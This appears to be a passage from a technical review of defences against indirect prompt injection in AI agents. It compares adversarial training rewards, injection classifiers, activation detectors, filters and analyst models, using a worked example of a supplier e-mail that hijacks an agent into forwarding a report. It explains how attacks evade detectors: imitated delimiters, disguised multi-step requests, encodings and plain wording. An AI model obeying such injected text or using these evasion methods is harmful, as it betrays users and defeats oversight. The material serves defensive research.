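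Very different failures receive the same reward of zero. Suppose the agent makes six attempts. Two are correct, two are hijacked and forward the report, and two stop after opening the e-mail and return no list. The mean reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each correct run scores +1.41 and each failed run scores −0.71. The hijacked agent needs to drop an action, and the agent that stopped early needs to continue, but both get the same score. That score also applies to every token in the run, so the correct steps in a hijacked run, such as searching the inbox and finding the due date, get −0.71 along with the forwarding.

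This reward gives the agent little help in finding the one kind of run that earns a reward, and none when all six attempts fail. It does not favour giving up, since an agent that stops earns nothing.

Yang and colleagues score the two failures separately. At each step, the agent receives +2 for recognising and refusing an attack or −8 for carrying it out. It also receives +1.2 for advancing the user's task or −2.5 for wasting the step. Refusing the attacker's line and continuing with the invoices would thus score +3.2, while refusing it and wasting the step would score −0.5. When they removed the progress reward, utility under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2% and benign utility from 77.9% to 57.4%. Removing the safety reward raised attack success from 4.2% to 23.7%. The exact reward sizes matter less than they seem to, because the training standardises each reward within its group. If a group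 contains only the scores +2 and −8, standardising gives the same values as it would for 1 and 0.

### Scoring each token

Peng and colleagues go further and score every token in a response. Their method, SecOPD, relies on the fact that the developer inserted the attack and can therefore take it out again. The model in training reads the contaminated e-mail and writes a response *z*. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the clean e-mail and calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. The score for token *t* is

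*A*ₜ = log *π*_teacher(*z*ₜ | clean e-mail) − log *π*_θ(*z*ₜ | contaminated e-mail)

with both probabilities also taking account of the tokens already written. Some invented figures show how this tells the failures apart.

| Token | Agent, contaminated e-mail | Teacher, clean e-mail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct due date | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| Start of the call that forwards the report | 0.60 | 0.001 | −6.40 |
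| End of the answer, before any list | 0.50 | 0.01 | −3.91 |

The teacher never saw the attack, so nothing in its input calls for forwarding anything. It therefore gives the forwarding call a very low score but still gives the due date a good one. An agent that gives up loses points where it stops. The method doesn't need a judge or a check of whether the task succeeded.

Peng and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen3.6-27B. They trained the three defended versions on about 19,000 text tasks with simple injections, then tested them on text tasks against a PISmith attacker trained for each model. The attacker had ten tries per case. On AgentDojo, they used one static attack.

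| Training method | Attack success, text tasks | Attack success, AgentDojo | Benign utility, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

SecOPD's gain on text tasks is very large, but on agent tasks it beat Meta SecAlign by only about eight cases in 949. Plain reinforcement learning resisted the attack better than either but lost the most utility. This is probably in part because its reward on attacked examples checked only whether the response followed the injection, so refusing the whole task would also have earned the reward.

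He and colleagues use a different pair of readings in *PIPETTE*. Both readings include the attack, but each has a note added after it. One note tells the agent to ignore the injected text and the other tells it to follow the text. The score of a token *y* is

*r*_tok(*y*) = log [*π*_θ(*y* | contaminated context, "ignore" note) / *π*_θ(*y* | contaminated context, "follow" note)]

A single note would also change the form of the prompt, and the agent might score well just for a change of format, such as ending its reasoning early. Both notes quote the attack in the same layout, so that effect should largely cancel out.

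Training subtracts the batch average from this token score, limits the result to between −2 and +2, multiplies it by 0.1, and adds it to the score for the whole run. Suppose a hijacked run has scored −0.71, the batch average is zero, and the forwarding call has a probability of 0.02 with the first note and 0.9 with the second. Its token score of −3.81 is limited to −2, which brings the total for that token to −0.91. A due date that is twice as likely with the first note as with the second would end at −0.64, so the forwarding call gets a modestly larger penalty. An agent that gives up gets no extra penalty at the point where it stops, because neither note contains an instruction to stop.

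He and colleagues argue that their version teaches the agent to recognise an attack and use the text around it, while SecOPD teaches it to behave as if the attack were absent. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that, as a side effect, their model's reasoning does not mention the injection, so a monitor that reads the reasoning for signs of an attack may find none.

### Reasoning before each action

PIPETTE also trains the agent to make two checks in its reasoning before it acts. The agent first checks whether the latest tool output contains an instruction or an attempt to redirect the task, and then whether every planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. It may use information from a tool output to pursue the user's goal, but may not treat the output as authorisation for a new one. The supplier's e-mail fails the first check because of the line about the auditor. The second check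 would stop the agent even if it had overlooked that line, because forwarding a report does not help answer a question about due dates.

The agent learns the format from 384 examples that the original model wrote when prompted to make the checks. During reinforcement learning, another language model judges whether the agent made both checks at each step. The agent earns a reward of up to 1 for this, weighted half as much as the main reward. The extra reasoning adds little time. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average time per task changed by between −0.47 and +0.62 seconds, depending on the type of task.

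Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Enemy*, use supervised fine-tuning to teach models a longer routine called InstruCoT. The model lists every instruction in its context without judging any, decides whether each one violates the system prompt, and then says which it will follow. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for the training examples, including clean ones, so that the model would also practise finding no violations. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the trained versions resisted 92.5% of attempts to change their behaviour, 98.0% of attempts to extract private information and 90.9% of attempts to produce harmful content.

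An e-mail agent's system prompt probably allows it to read, send and forward messages, so the attacker's instruction might not violate it. The manager's question about invoices is a much narrower standard for judging that instruction. Chang and colleagues' routine seems better suited to an assistant with a restricted role than to an agent with general powers.

He and colleagues measured what each part of PIPETTE's training contributes, using Qwen3-4B and a static attack that imitates the markers between speakers.

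| Training | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Reward for the whole run | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| The same, with reasoning checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| The same, with token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The simple reward accounts for most of the protection and about half of the rise in utility under attack. The reasoning checks account for most of the rest of that rise. The token scores account for four more clean tasks out of 97, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that token-level feedback restores utility.

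### The cost in benign utility

Training an agent on attacks often makes it worse at its ordinary work. He and colleagues trained agents on each of the three attack collections compared in the previous section, then tested them on the 97 clean tasks in AgentDojo.

| Model and source of attacks | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | PIPETTE's full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
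| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 61.86% | 49.48% | 54.64% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 61.86% | 53.61% | 60.82% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 61.86% | 58.76% | 59.79% | 64.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 40.21% | 15.46% | 29.90% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 40.21% | 16.49% | 25.77% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 40.21% | 29.90% | 35.05% | 41.24% |

Reinforcement learning kept more utility than supervised fine-tuning in all six comparisons, which is consistent with the idea that agents benefit from practising on their own runs. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama model completed only 15 of the 97 tasks, down from 39. After PIPETTE's full training, it completed 40, and the Qwen model completed 63, up from 60. Gains of one and three tasks could be chance, so the safest conclusion is that the full method avoided the loss of utility.

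Supervised training on PIPETTE's collection gave a lower worst attack success rate than ordinary reinforcement learning on both models, by a wide margin on Qwen3-4B. Some of that resistance may come from the agents doing less of everything. The Qwen model completed three fewer benign tasks, which is too few to explain the gap, but the Llama model completed ten fewer, which could explain more of it.

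Larger models may lose less utility from this training. Peng and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model kept its benign utility after Meta SecAlign's training, but in He and colleagues' tests the Llama-3.1-8B version completed 29 clean tasks, ten fewer than the original. Yang and colleagues report an even bigger drop for the same model, from 72.7% to 45.6%. Their score for the undefended model is far above the 40.21% that He and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. The two groups must therefore have used different tasks or settings, so only comparisons within each paper mean much.

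The measured loss of benign utility can differ between research teams, even for the same model and benchmark. Peng and colleagues found that SecOPD lowered benign utility on AgentDojo from 92.8% to 90.7%, a loss of two tasks. Tests of the same released model by He and colleagues found a loss of nine tasks, from 93.81% to 84.54%. Part of the loss may have little to do with the model treating instructions as suspect. Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that the original model solved and the SecOPD model did not, and found only four errors in mathematical reasoning. In 20 cases, the model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, and in 10 it stopped before finishing. The other 12 failures came from formatting or automatic marking.

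### How well PIPETTE's agents resist attack

The next table gives PIPETTE's results on AgentDojo for the four models tested. The static column is an average over five attacks and 420 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. Each adaptive attack makes about 250 attempts per pairing. One is the tree search described above, and the other is a genetic search, which keeps a varied population of attack texts and generates new ones from them.

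| Model and defence | Static attacks | Tree search | Genetic search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 33.29% | not tested | not tested | 61.86% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 0.48% | not tested | not tested | 64.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 13.48% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 0.81% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.43% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 41.24% |
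| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 17.71% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.52% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.48% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instruction hierarchy only | 47.29% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2.24% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.48% |

Trained defences perform almost the same against static attacks. On Qwen3.6-27B, these attacks succeed about 0.5% of the time against both SecOPD and PIPETTE, but the genetic search succeeds against SecOPD on 12 of the 40 test cases and against PIPETTE on two. On the second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, PIPETTE's average attack success rate ranged from 0.50% to 1.75% across the four models.

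The adaptive results come from 40 cases where static attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B. This makes the test hard in one respect, but it is easy in another because the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters and its prompts contained nothing about how PIPETTE works. A stronger attacker with a larger budget would probably do better, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

The comparison with the other defences also favours PIPETTE somewhat, because its agents trained on multi-step tasks with tools, including some that AgentDojo also uses. SecOPD's model had trained only on text tasks and had never practised ignoring an injection partway through a series of tool calls. The results show that the complete PIPETTE method produces a stronger agent than the released SecOPD model, but some of the advantage may come from the training tasks rather than from how the method assigns rewards.

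On the largest model, utility under attack also fell from 97.5% to 87.5% in the tree search and to 90.0% in the genetic search. With SecOPD, it was 95.0% and 92.5%, respectively. These figures make SecOPD look slightly better than it is, because a run counts as useful even if the agent forwards the report as well as listing the invoices.

### Shortcuts

A model in training will pick up any feature that separates right from wrong responses, whether or not the developer intended it. The developer wants the agent to decide which instructions to follow based on who has the authority to give them, but several simpler rules fit most training sets equally well. An agent could learn to distrust every sentence phrased as a command, to ignore whatever comes at the end of a document, or to watch for text that looks like an attack.

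Utility is most likely to be lost because the model learns to distrust commands. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a French translation of a passage that includes the sentence "Tell me the capital of France". The model should translate that sentence with the rest, but one that has learned to suppress commands leaves it out. The finance manager would have the same problem if she asked what her suppliers wanted from her, since requests like "please reply by Friday" are part of the answer.

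In the standard training data, the users' tasks came from one collection and the injected tasks from another, so a model could have told them apart by subject alone. For DRIP, Liu and colleagues drew both from the same collection. The same sentence appears in one training example as the user's instruction, which the model has to carry out, and in another as part of the data, where the model has to treat it as content. GPT-4o wrote the correct responses, with instructions to process every sentence of the data, and a second copy of GPT-4o checked that none of the responses had obeyed the injected text.

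The position of the injected instruction is a simpler clue that a model could learn to rely on. StruQ's training examples always put it at the end of the data, and SecOPD's put it at the beginning or the end, but an attacker can place a line anywhere in an e-mail, including between the amount and the due date. This is a reason to suspect that models learn position as a shortcut, though it doesn't show that they do. The problem is easy to avoid. DRIP spreads the injections evenly over the beginning, middle and end. InstruCoT also varies which part of the context contains the attack, including the user's own message, and how far the injected instruction strays from the agent's usual subject.

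Models may also rely on delimiters. If an agent learns to follow only commands that come after a certain marker, attackers will try to imitate the marker. Chen and colleagues tested this on StruQ with near copies of its delimiters, changing the spacing, capitals, spelling or wording. The best of these attacks succeeded 96% of the time on undefended models and 1% of the time after training. Chen and colleagues credit the reserved tokens, which outside text cannot reproduce. In He and colleagues' tests, though, imitation markers remained the most successful static attack against PIPETTE on three of its four models, at 1.43% on Qwen3-4B, 2.14% on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.05% on GPT-OSS-20B. These rates are low, but they fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking largely from the style of the text.

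The most direct evidence that trained agents rely on a shortcut, rejecting instructions because they look like attacks, comes from Yang and colleagues, who rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand. They kept the attacker's goal, the location of the injection and the targeted tool, and changed only the presentation, so that the harmful action became one step in a plausible office task, after several reasonable steps. Against the Meta SecAlign model, the originals succeeded 3 times out of 48 and the rewritten versions 10 times. An agent that checked whether the writer had the authority to give instructions should have resisted both versions, since an outsider wrote them all. However, better-disguised attacks may be harder for any agent to resist, however it was trained, and 48 cases is a small sample.

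Yang and colleagues respond with CoDeL, a method that trains the agent against disguises that keep changing. In each of ten rounds, CoDeL searches for attacks that still work on the current agent, then trains the agent on them with the separate rewards for safety and progress. The search favours attacks with a long delay between the agent reading the injection and taking its first wrong step. For example, if the agent reads the injection at step 2 of a ten-step run and first departs from the manager's task at step 6, the delay is 4/10, or 0.4. The search scores each type of attack by multiplying its average delay by its success rate, then adding a bonus for types it has seldom tried.

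The attacks' success rate fell from 29.4% in the first round to 3.2% in the last. When Yang and colleagues instead trained on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rate fell to 4.5% within three rounds, after which the agent had little left to learn from them. In the final test, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the agent trained on fixed attacks and 4.2% of the time against the agent trained with the full method. Without the preference for delayed attacks, the rate was 7.0%. On two sets of adaptive attacks that CoDeL's agent had not trained on, the success rates were 8.1% and 12.4%, compared with 18.9% and about 17.5% for Meta SecAlign.

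These tests are not fully independent of the agent's training, because the agent trained on AgentDojo and both sets of adaptive attacks use AgentDojo's tasks. Familiarity with the tasks might also explain why CoDeL raised benign utility on that benchmark from 63.2% to 77.9%, when most adversarial training lowers it. A further test set of 132 disguised attacks came from CoDeL's own search program, so the agent had practised against the same style of attack. He and colleagues separated training and test tasks more strictly, but they did not test attacks disguised in this way.

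All the methods that teach a model to ignore every instruction in its data still take a more basic shortcut, even though the user may want some of those instructions followed. The manager may, for example, ask her agent to follow a checklist from a colleague. Peng and colleagues state that their method cannot protect an agent that has to work out from context which parts of its input to trust. PIPETTE's second check is in principle better suited to the checklist, because following the checklist serves a goal the manager set.

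## Building a classifier that screens incoming text

Most developers who build on a commercial model cannot change its weights, so they cannot train it to resist malicious instructions. They can still put a classifier between the tools and the agent to check each e-mail or web page before the agent reads it. Developers who have trained their agent may want a classifier as well, because adaptive attacks still sometimes succeed against the trained agents described above.

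### From a text to a decision

The simplest detectors are small text classifiers. Yin and colleagues describe Meta's PromptGuard as a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a language model that reads a passage and returns a score instead of writing a reply. PromptGuard has 86 million parameters, about 2% as many as Qwen3-4B. Li and Liu (2024) introduced PIGuard, another classifier built on DeBERTa, under the name InjecGuard.

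Training starts from texts labelled *y* = 1 if they contain an injection and *y* = 0 if they do not. The classifier gives each text a score *p* between 0 and 1, and training usually reduces the loss

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

An injected text with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss, while a harmless text with the same score adds 2.30. Li and Liu trained PIGuard on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injected ones, mostly from 20 public datasets. About one in five training texts contained an attack, a far higher share than in a normal inbox. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a real e-mail has a 90% chance of being malicious.

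The software flags every text that scores above a threshold. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold of 0.5 for PromptGuard, whose scores mostly fall below 0.2 or above 0.8, so moving the threshold slightly changes few decisions. In general, a lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. A developer can choose a threshold by scoring 10,000 ordinary documents from the agent's own work and picking the value that only ten of them exceed. The false-positive rate on similar documents should then be about 0.1%.

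### When attacks are rare, most alerts are false

Suppose an agent reads 1,000,000 documents, 100 of which contain an injection. A classifier that catches 90% of injections flags 90 of these and misses 10. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless documents, so fewer than 1% of the documents it flags contain an injection.

| False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
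|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

where *b* is the base rate (the share of documents that contain an injection), *d* is the share of attacks that the classifier catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. When attacks are this rare, better detection barely changes the result. Catching all 100 attacks at a 1% false-positive rate would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.89% to 0.99%. The base rate itself matters a great deal, though. If an attacker targeted the inbox so heavily that one document in 100 contained an injection, almost half of the alerts would be real even at a false-positive rate of 1%.

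False alarms also accumulate within a task. If the agent opens 20 harmless e-mails to answer the manager's question, and the classifier's errors are independent, a 1% false-positive rate gives an 18% chance of flagging at least one. At a 0.1% rate, the chance is 2%.

Very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. If a classifier raises no false alarms on *n* harmless documents, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 harmless documents with no false alarms.

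### Reading the agent's activations

A text classifier works only from the words, but the agent's own model may contain more useful evidence. AEGIS, which Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, propose, looks for signs of an instruction in that model's internal activations. As the model reads a document, AEGIS takes the activations from several layers, starting at the middle of the network. In each layer it measures how far they lie along the direction

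*w* ∝ *Σ*⁻¹(*μ*_I − *μ*_K)

where *μ*_I is the average activation for instructions and *μ*_K is the average for ordinary text. The difference between the averages points from ordinary text towards instructions. *Σ* describes how activations vary among instructions, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to that variation, so two differently worded requests for a summary should score alike. Chen and colleagues estimated the direction from 200 harmless and 200 injected examples.

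AEGIS then standardises each layer's score against harmless text and adds up the results. An e-mail that scores 1.5, 2.5 and 2.0 standard deviations above the harmless average in three layers has a total of 6.0. The software flags the e-mail if its total exceeds a threshold, which the developer also sets on harmless text. Combining layers helps because a harmless document that scores high in one layer may not score high in the others. If three layers each wrongly flagged 10% of harmless documents independently, only 2.8% of those documents would be flagged by two or more layers. Layers of the same model are not fully independent, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

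On Qwen3-4B, AEGIS missed at most 0.21% of attacks of each of the eight types tested. Chen and colleagues give the false-positive rate as 0.29% in their text but 2.9% in their results table, and only the higher figure is consistent with their reported accuracy of about 98.5%. In the million-document example, the two rates would mean about 2,900 and 29,000 false alarms. The false-positive rates for two Llama models, at their default settings, were 2.0% and 4.75%.

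These results come from seven standard language tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection, and the training data included examples of two of the eight attack types tested. A working inbox would be a harder test because AEGIS learns to separate instructions from ordinary text, so it might also flag harmless requests such as a supplier's "please reply by Friday". It takes about 120 milliseconds per text, compared with under 10 for some small classifiers and more than a second for a language model prompted to act as a judge. It also requires access to the model's activations, which most developers who use a commercial model don't have.

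### Watching for changed behaviour

A developer can also run a model on suspicious text and check whether the text changes what the model does. In known-answer detection, the software asks a separate model to repeat a secret phrase and ignore the text that follows. The model should repeat the phrase if the text is harmless, but it may follow an injection instead, so the software flags the text if the phrase is missing from the response.

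An ordinary model resists too many injections for this test to be reliable. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore fine-tune the spare model to be *more* vulnerable, while leaving the agent's model unchanged. They treat the training as a game between an attacker and the detector, with two alternating steps:

1. *The attacker's step.* The detector's weights stay fixed. The training program adjusts the injected texts, using gradients, so that the detector still repeats the secret phrase while the agent's model carries out the injected task.

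2. *The detector's step.* The injected texts stay fixed. The program updates the detector's weights so that it fails to repeat the phrase after these texts but still repeats it after harmless ones.

This is a minimax problem, because training the detector minimises the errors that the attacker's step is designed to maximise. The attacker needs a text whose instructions the agent follows but the detector ignores. Such texts should become harder to find as the detector becomes easier to hijack.

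In Liu and colleagues' tests on seven text tasks, DataSentinel's false-positive rate was close to zero and it missed at most 7% of attacks. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model had a false-positive rate of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of attacks that used optimised text. DataSentinel works less well when the attacker wants the model to do the same kind of task as the user does, but give a wrong answer. For example, a spammer might add words that make a spam filter label his message as legitimate. The message then contains no new instruction for the detector to follow, so the detector still outputs the secret phrase.

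MELON checks the agent's actions instead of a secret phrase. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked and compares the tool calls from the two runs. Without the manager's question, the agent has no legitimate reason to forward a report, so a forwarding call that appears in both runs probably came from the e-mail. The second run takes extra compute, and *PIPETTE* (He et al.) notes that MELON can also block legitimate calls that depend on a tool output. If the manager asked the agent to follow a colleague's checklist, for instance, the steps would come from the checklist in both runs, so MELON could block them.

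He and colleagues compared four of these detectors on Qwen3-4B. The attack figures below are averages over five static attacks on AgentDojo.

| Detector | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| PromptGuard | 10.29% | 25.52% | 63.92% |
| PIGuard | 3.33% | 33.76% | 63.92% |
| DataSentinel | 23.38% | 36.10% | 57.73% |
| MELON | 3.86% | 37.67% | 54.64% |

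PIGuard and MELON reduced attack success by about 90%, though both did less well on Agent Security Bench. DataSentinel reduced it by less than a third. PIGuard looks like the best choice here, since it also caused no measurable loss on clean tasks. However, under attack, the agent completed fewer of its users' tasks with every detector than with no defence.

### What to do with a flagged document

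Much of that loss comes from what the software does after an alert. In He and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard, PIGuard and DataSentinel discarded the whole flagged tool output, including any information the agent needed. The loss was clearest under the attack that imitates the markers between speakers. PromptGuard cut the attack's success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%, but the agent then finished only 16.19% of user tasks, compared with 31.90% for the undefended agent. The PIPETTE-trained agent finished 58.10% of tasks while allowing 1.43% of attacks to succeed. Discarding flagged output may still be reasonable when the agent has many interchangeable sources, such as news articles on the same event.

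DataFilter removes injected instructions from a document and passes on the rest. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to read the user's request and the document, then write out the cleaned text. They built the training examples from about 19,000 ordinary instruction tasks. In three quarters of the examples, they inserted an instruction from another task at the beginning, middle or end of the text, and they left the rest unchanged. The correct output is always the original text.

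Getting the filter to copy text reliably was difficult. Early versions deleted the injection and then invented an ending for the document, so Wang and colleagues trained the filter on texts that stop abruptly. Other versions repeated the output endlessly until the team added a special marker for its end. Tool outputs often arrive as structured data, which the filter could break by deleting a bracket. The software therefore splits such data into fields, filters each one, and reassembles them.

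The filter needs the user's request so that it can keep sentences relevant to the task. A version trained without the request blocked every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting every sentence that resembled an instruction, including harmless ones. One e-mail in that benchmark, for example, contains a to-do list for the week, which an agent may need to answer the user.

With GPT-4o as the agent, DataFilter kept attack success at or below 1.2% on four static AgentDojo attacks. It lowered the share of user tasks completed without an attack only from 81.4% to 79.4%. When attacks told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, it completed 72.7% of user tasks with DataFilter and 29.5% with PromptGuard. The filter adds less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task. It handles long user prompts poorly, so developers have to extract the request from any surrounding instructions. It is also far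 from secure against a determined attacker, since an adaptive search still succeeded 83% of the time.

The software can also ask the user. The manager may know whether her company has an outside auditor, which neither the classifier nor the agent can tell from the e-mail. But at a 1% false-positive rate, about 99 in 100 alerts in the million-document example are false, and if she has to review them all, she will probably start approving them without reading. Asking makes more sense when the agent is about to do something consequential, such as sending a file outside the company. Google includes user confirmation among the fixed rules that protect its Workspace office products.

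### Trigger words

Classifiers often flag text because of single words that are common in attacks. To measure this, Li and Liu identified words that are more common in attacks than in ordinary text, then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of them. The four open-source classifiers they tested, including PromptGuard, each wrongly flagged at least 40% of these sentences, where random guessing would flag 50%. One classifier flagged a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, apparently because it gave nearly all its attention to the word "ignore". The commercial classifier LakeraGuard flagged far fewer of the harmless sentences but missed more real attacks.

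To repair the trained classifier, Li and Liu first run it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so the classifier is overreacting to any token it flags. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of these tokens, and Li and Liu add them to the training data. The resulting model, PIGuard, had an average accuracy above 83% across ordinary text, attacks and the trigger-word sentences. The gain may be smaller on text written by people, because the same language model wrote both the trigger-word sentences and the additional training sentences.

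### Unfamiliar wording, encodings and languages

Classifiers that rely on trigger words also miss attacks that don't contain them. Wang and colleagues tested this on InjecAgent, a benchmark that places an attacker's instruction in a single tool output. Against undefended GPT-4o, plain instructions succeeded 34.4% of the time, and the same instructions with an emphatic order to ignore everything else succeeded 38.6%. PromptGuard cut the success rate of the emphatic version to 0.1%, but that of the plain version only to 33.8%. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' tests of AEGIS, PIGuard missed 77% of plain injections but under 1% of those that combined several familiar tricks.

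A classifier like this may mostly block attacks that the agent would have resisted anyway. On AgentDojo, attacks that told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded 3.2% of the time against GPT-4o with no defence. The most successful attack added details such as the user's name to appear legitimate, and PromptGuard reduced its success rate only from 42.5% to 35.7%.

Adding plain instructions to the training set helps. DataFilter, which was trained on them, reduced their success rate on InjecAgent from 34.4% to 2.0%. Giving the classifier the user's request probably helps too, since a plain instruction may look ordinary until the classifier compares it with the task. Rewording is still a problem. A paper on task alignment by He and colleagues describes attacks that avoid commands and present the harmful action as something a team has already agreed on.

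Encodings and foreign languages can create a similar gap between the two models. A large agent model may be able to read text in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and symbols, or in a language that was rare in a small classifier's training data. Li and Liu found that public training sets contained few examples of some formats that attackers often use, such as spreadsheet files. They generated 435 more examples in 17 formats, including web pages, log files, translations and Base64, but that is only about 26 per format. Software can also decode standard encodings before screening. Developers should measure missed attacks separately for each language and format, because an overall average can hide a complete failure in one.

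### Data unlike the training set

Good test results may not carry over to new kinds of data. DataSentinel's false-positive rate was close to zero in its creators' tests, but when Wang and colleagues added it to a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, the share of user tasks completed without an attack fell from 81.4% to 36.6%. They blame false alarms, but that does not fit all of their results, because the agent completed 63.0% of user tasks when a simple attack was present, and false alarms on harmless tool outputs should have reduced that figure too. On the same benchmark with Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues found a loss of only four tasks out of 97. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but both results show that a low error rate on short text tasks does not guarantee a low error rate in an agent.

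The first version of PromptGuard gave an even more extreme result in Chen and colleagues' tests, flagging 92.57% of harmless texts at its default threshold. When Wang and colleagues used the second version, GPT-4o's benign utility fell by about ten percentage points. A developer should treat any default threshold as provisional and reset it using documents from the agent's own tools. The developer can then add the harmless documents that the classifier flags to its training data.

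### Google Workspace's retraining cycle

Attacks and documents both keep changing, so a classifier needs regular retraining. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for products such as Gmail and Docs. The company collects new attacks from human red-teamers, automated red-teaming, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate, and record its technique and effect in a central catalogue.

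A program then generates variants of the catalogued attacks, and Google divides these variants into training and validation sets. Google retrains its classifiers on the training set and uses the new examples to improve the prompts for its language-model defences. Finally, it simulates attacks on Workspace applications with and without the updated defence and compares the results. Gavish gives no detection or false-positive rates, so outsiders cannot judge how well the cycle works.

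As with the agent's own training, variants of one attack should not appear in both the training and validation sets, so a developer copying this process could hold back whole types of attack for validation. Adding recent harmless documents would also help stop retraining from gradually increasing false alarms.

An attack may spread before the retrained classifier is ready. In the meantime, Google uses rules it can change quickly, such as restricting which tools the agent may use in sequence or blocking a particular text pattern. Blocking a pattern stops only attacks with that wording.

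## Using an analyst model to check the agent's actions

A classifier that looks for attack wording can always encounter wording it doesn't know. An analyst model avoids part of this problem by examining what the agent is about to do. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a shift from asking whether an instruction is harmful to asking whether it serves the user's tasks.

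### Judging the action instead of the text

Suppose the attacker rewrites his line in the supplier's e-mail as a polite note saying that the outside auditor now gets the quarterly report with each payment schedule. A text classifier will probably let the note through, because it contains no command or familiar trigger phrase and honest suppliers write similar ones. As described above, PromptGuard barely reduced the success of plainly worded instructions.

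*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version of Meta's PromptGuard was meant to detect any attempt to redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Meta restricted the second version to explicit override tricks and built an analyst model called AlignmentCheck to detect the other attempts.

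AlignmentCheck prompts a large language model with the user's goal, the agent's steps so far and the action it now proposes. In the example, the manager wants to know which invoices are due. The agent has searched the inbox and opened an e-mail, and now proposes to send the quarterly report to an outside address. Sending the report has an effect outside the conversation and does not help to list the due dates, so the analyst model should flag it, even if the attacker's instruction is politely worded.

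In a published trace that follows the same pattern, a user asked an agent to visit the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send them feedback. AlignmentCheck passed the agent's request for Dora's site, then flagged its request for a third site that the user had never mentioned. In another trace, the user wanted items added to a shopping cart, but a line planted in the search results was written as if the user had changed his mind. The agent concluded that the request had changed and listed the user's saved apartments. Meta tried six Llama models as the analyst on this trace, and all six flagged the action. The smallest, with one billion parameters, did so for the wrong reason, since its explanation criticised the agent's product searches, which the user had asked for.

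The method is weaker when the attacker's action resembles the user's task, as in the competition's e-mail scenario. AlignmentCheck's prompt tells the model to pass any action related to the goal, any action without an apparent effect, and any doubtful case. These rules reduce false alarms, but they would probably let the e-mail attack through.

### What the analyst may see

An analyst with more context can make better judgements, but the context may contain the attacker's text. Published designs differ in how much context they give the analyst. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's User Alignment Critic, which receives the least. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes IntentGuard, which receives everything the agent does.

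| Design | What it reads | What follows an alert |
|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | The user's goal and metadata about the proposed action | The Critic vetoes the action and sends feedback to the agent |
| AlignmentCheck | The user's goal and the agent's reasoning and actions, without tool outputs | The software stops the run |
| Task Shield | All messages, including tool outputs | The software blocks the call, or attaches a warning to the tool output |
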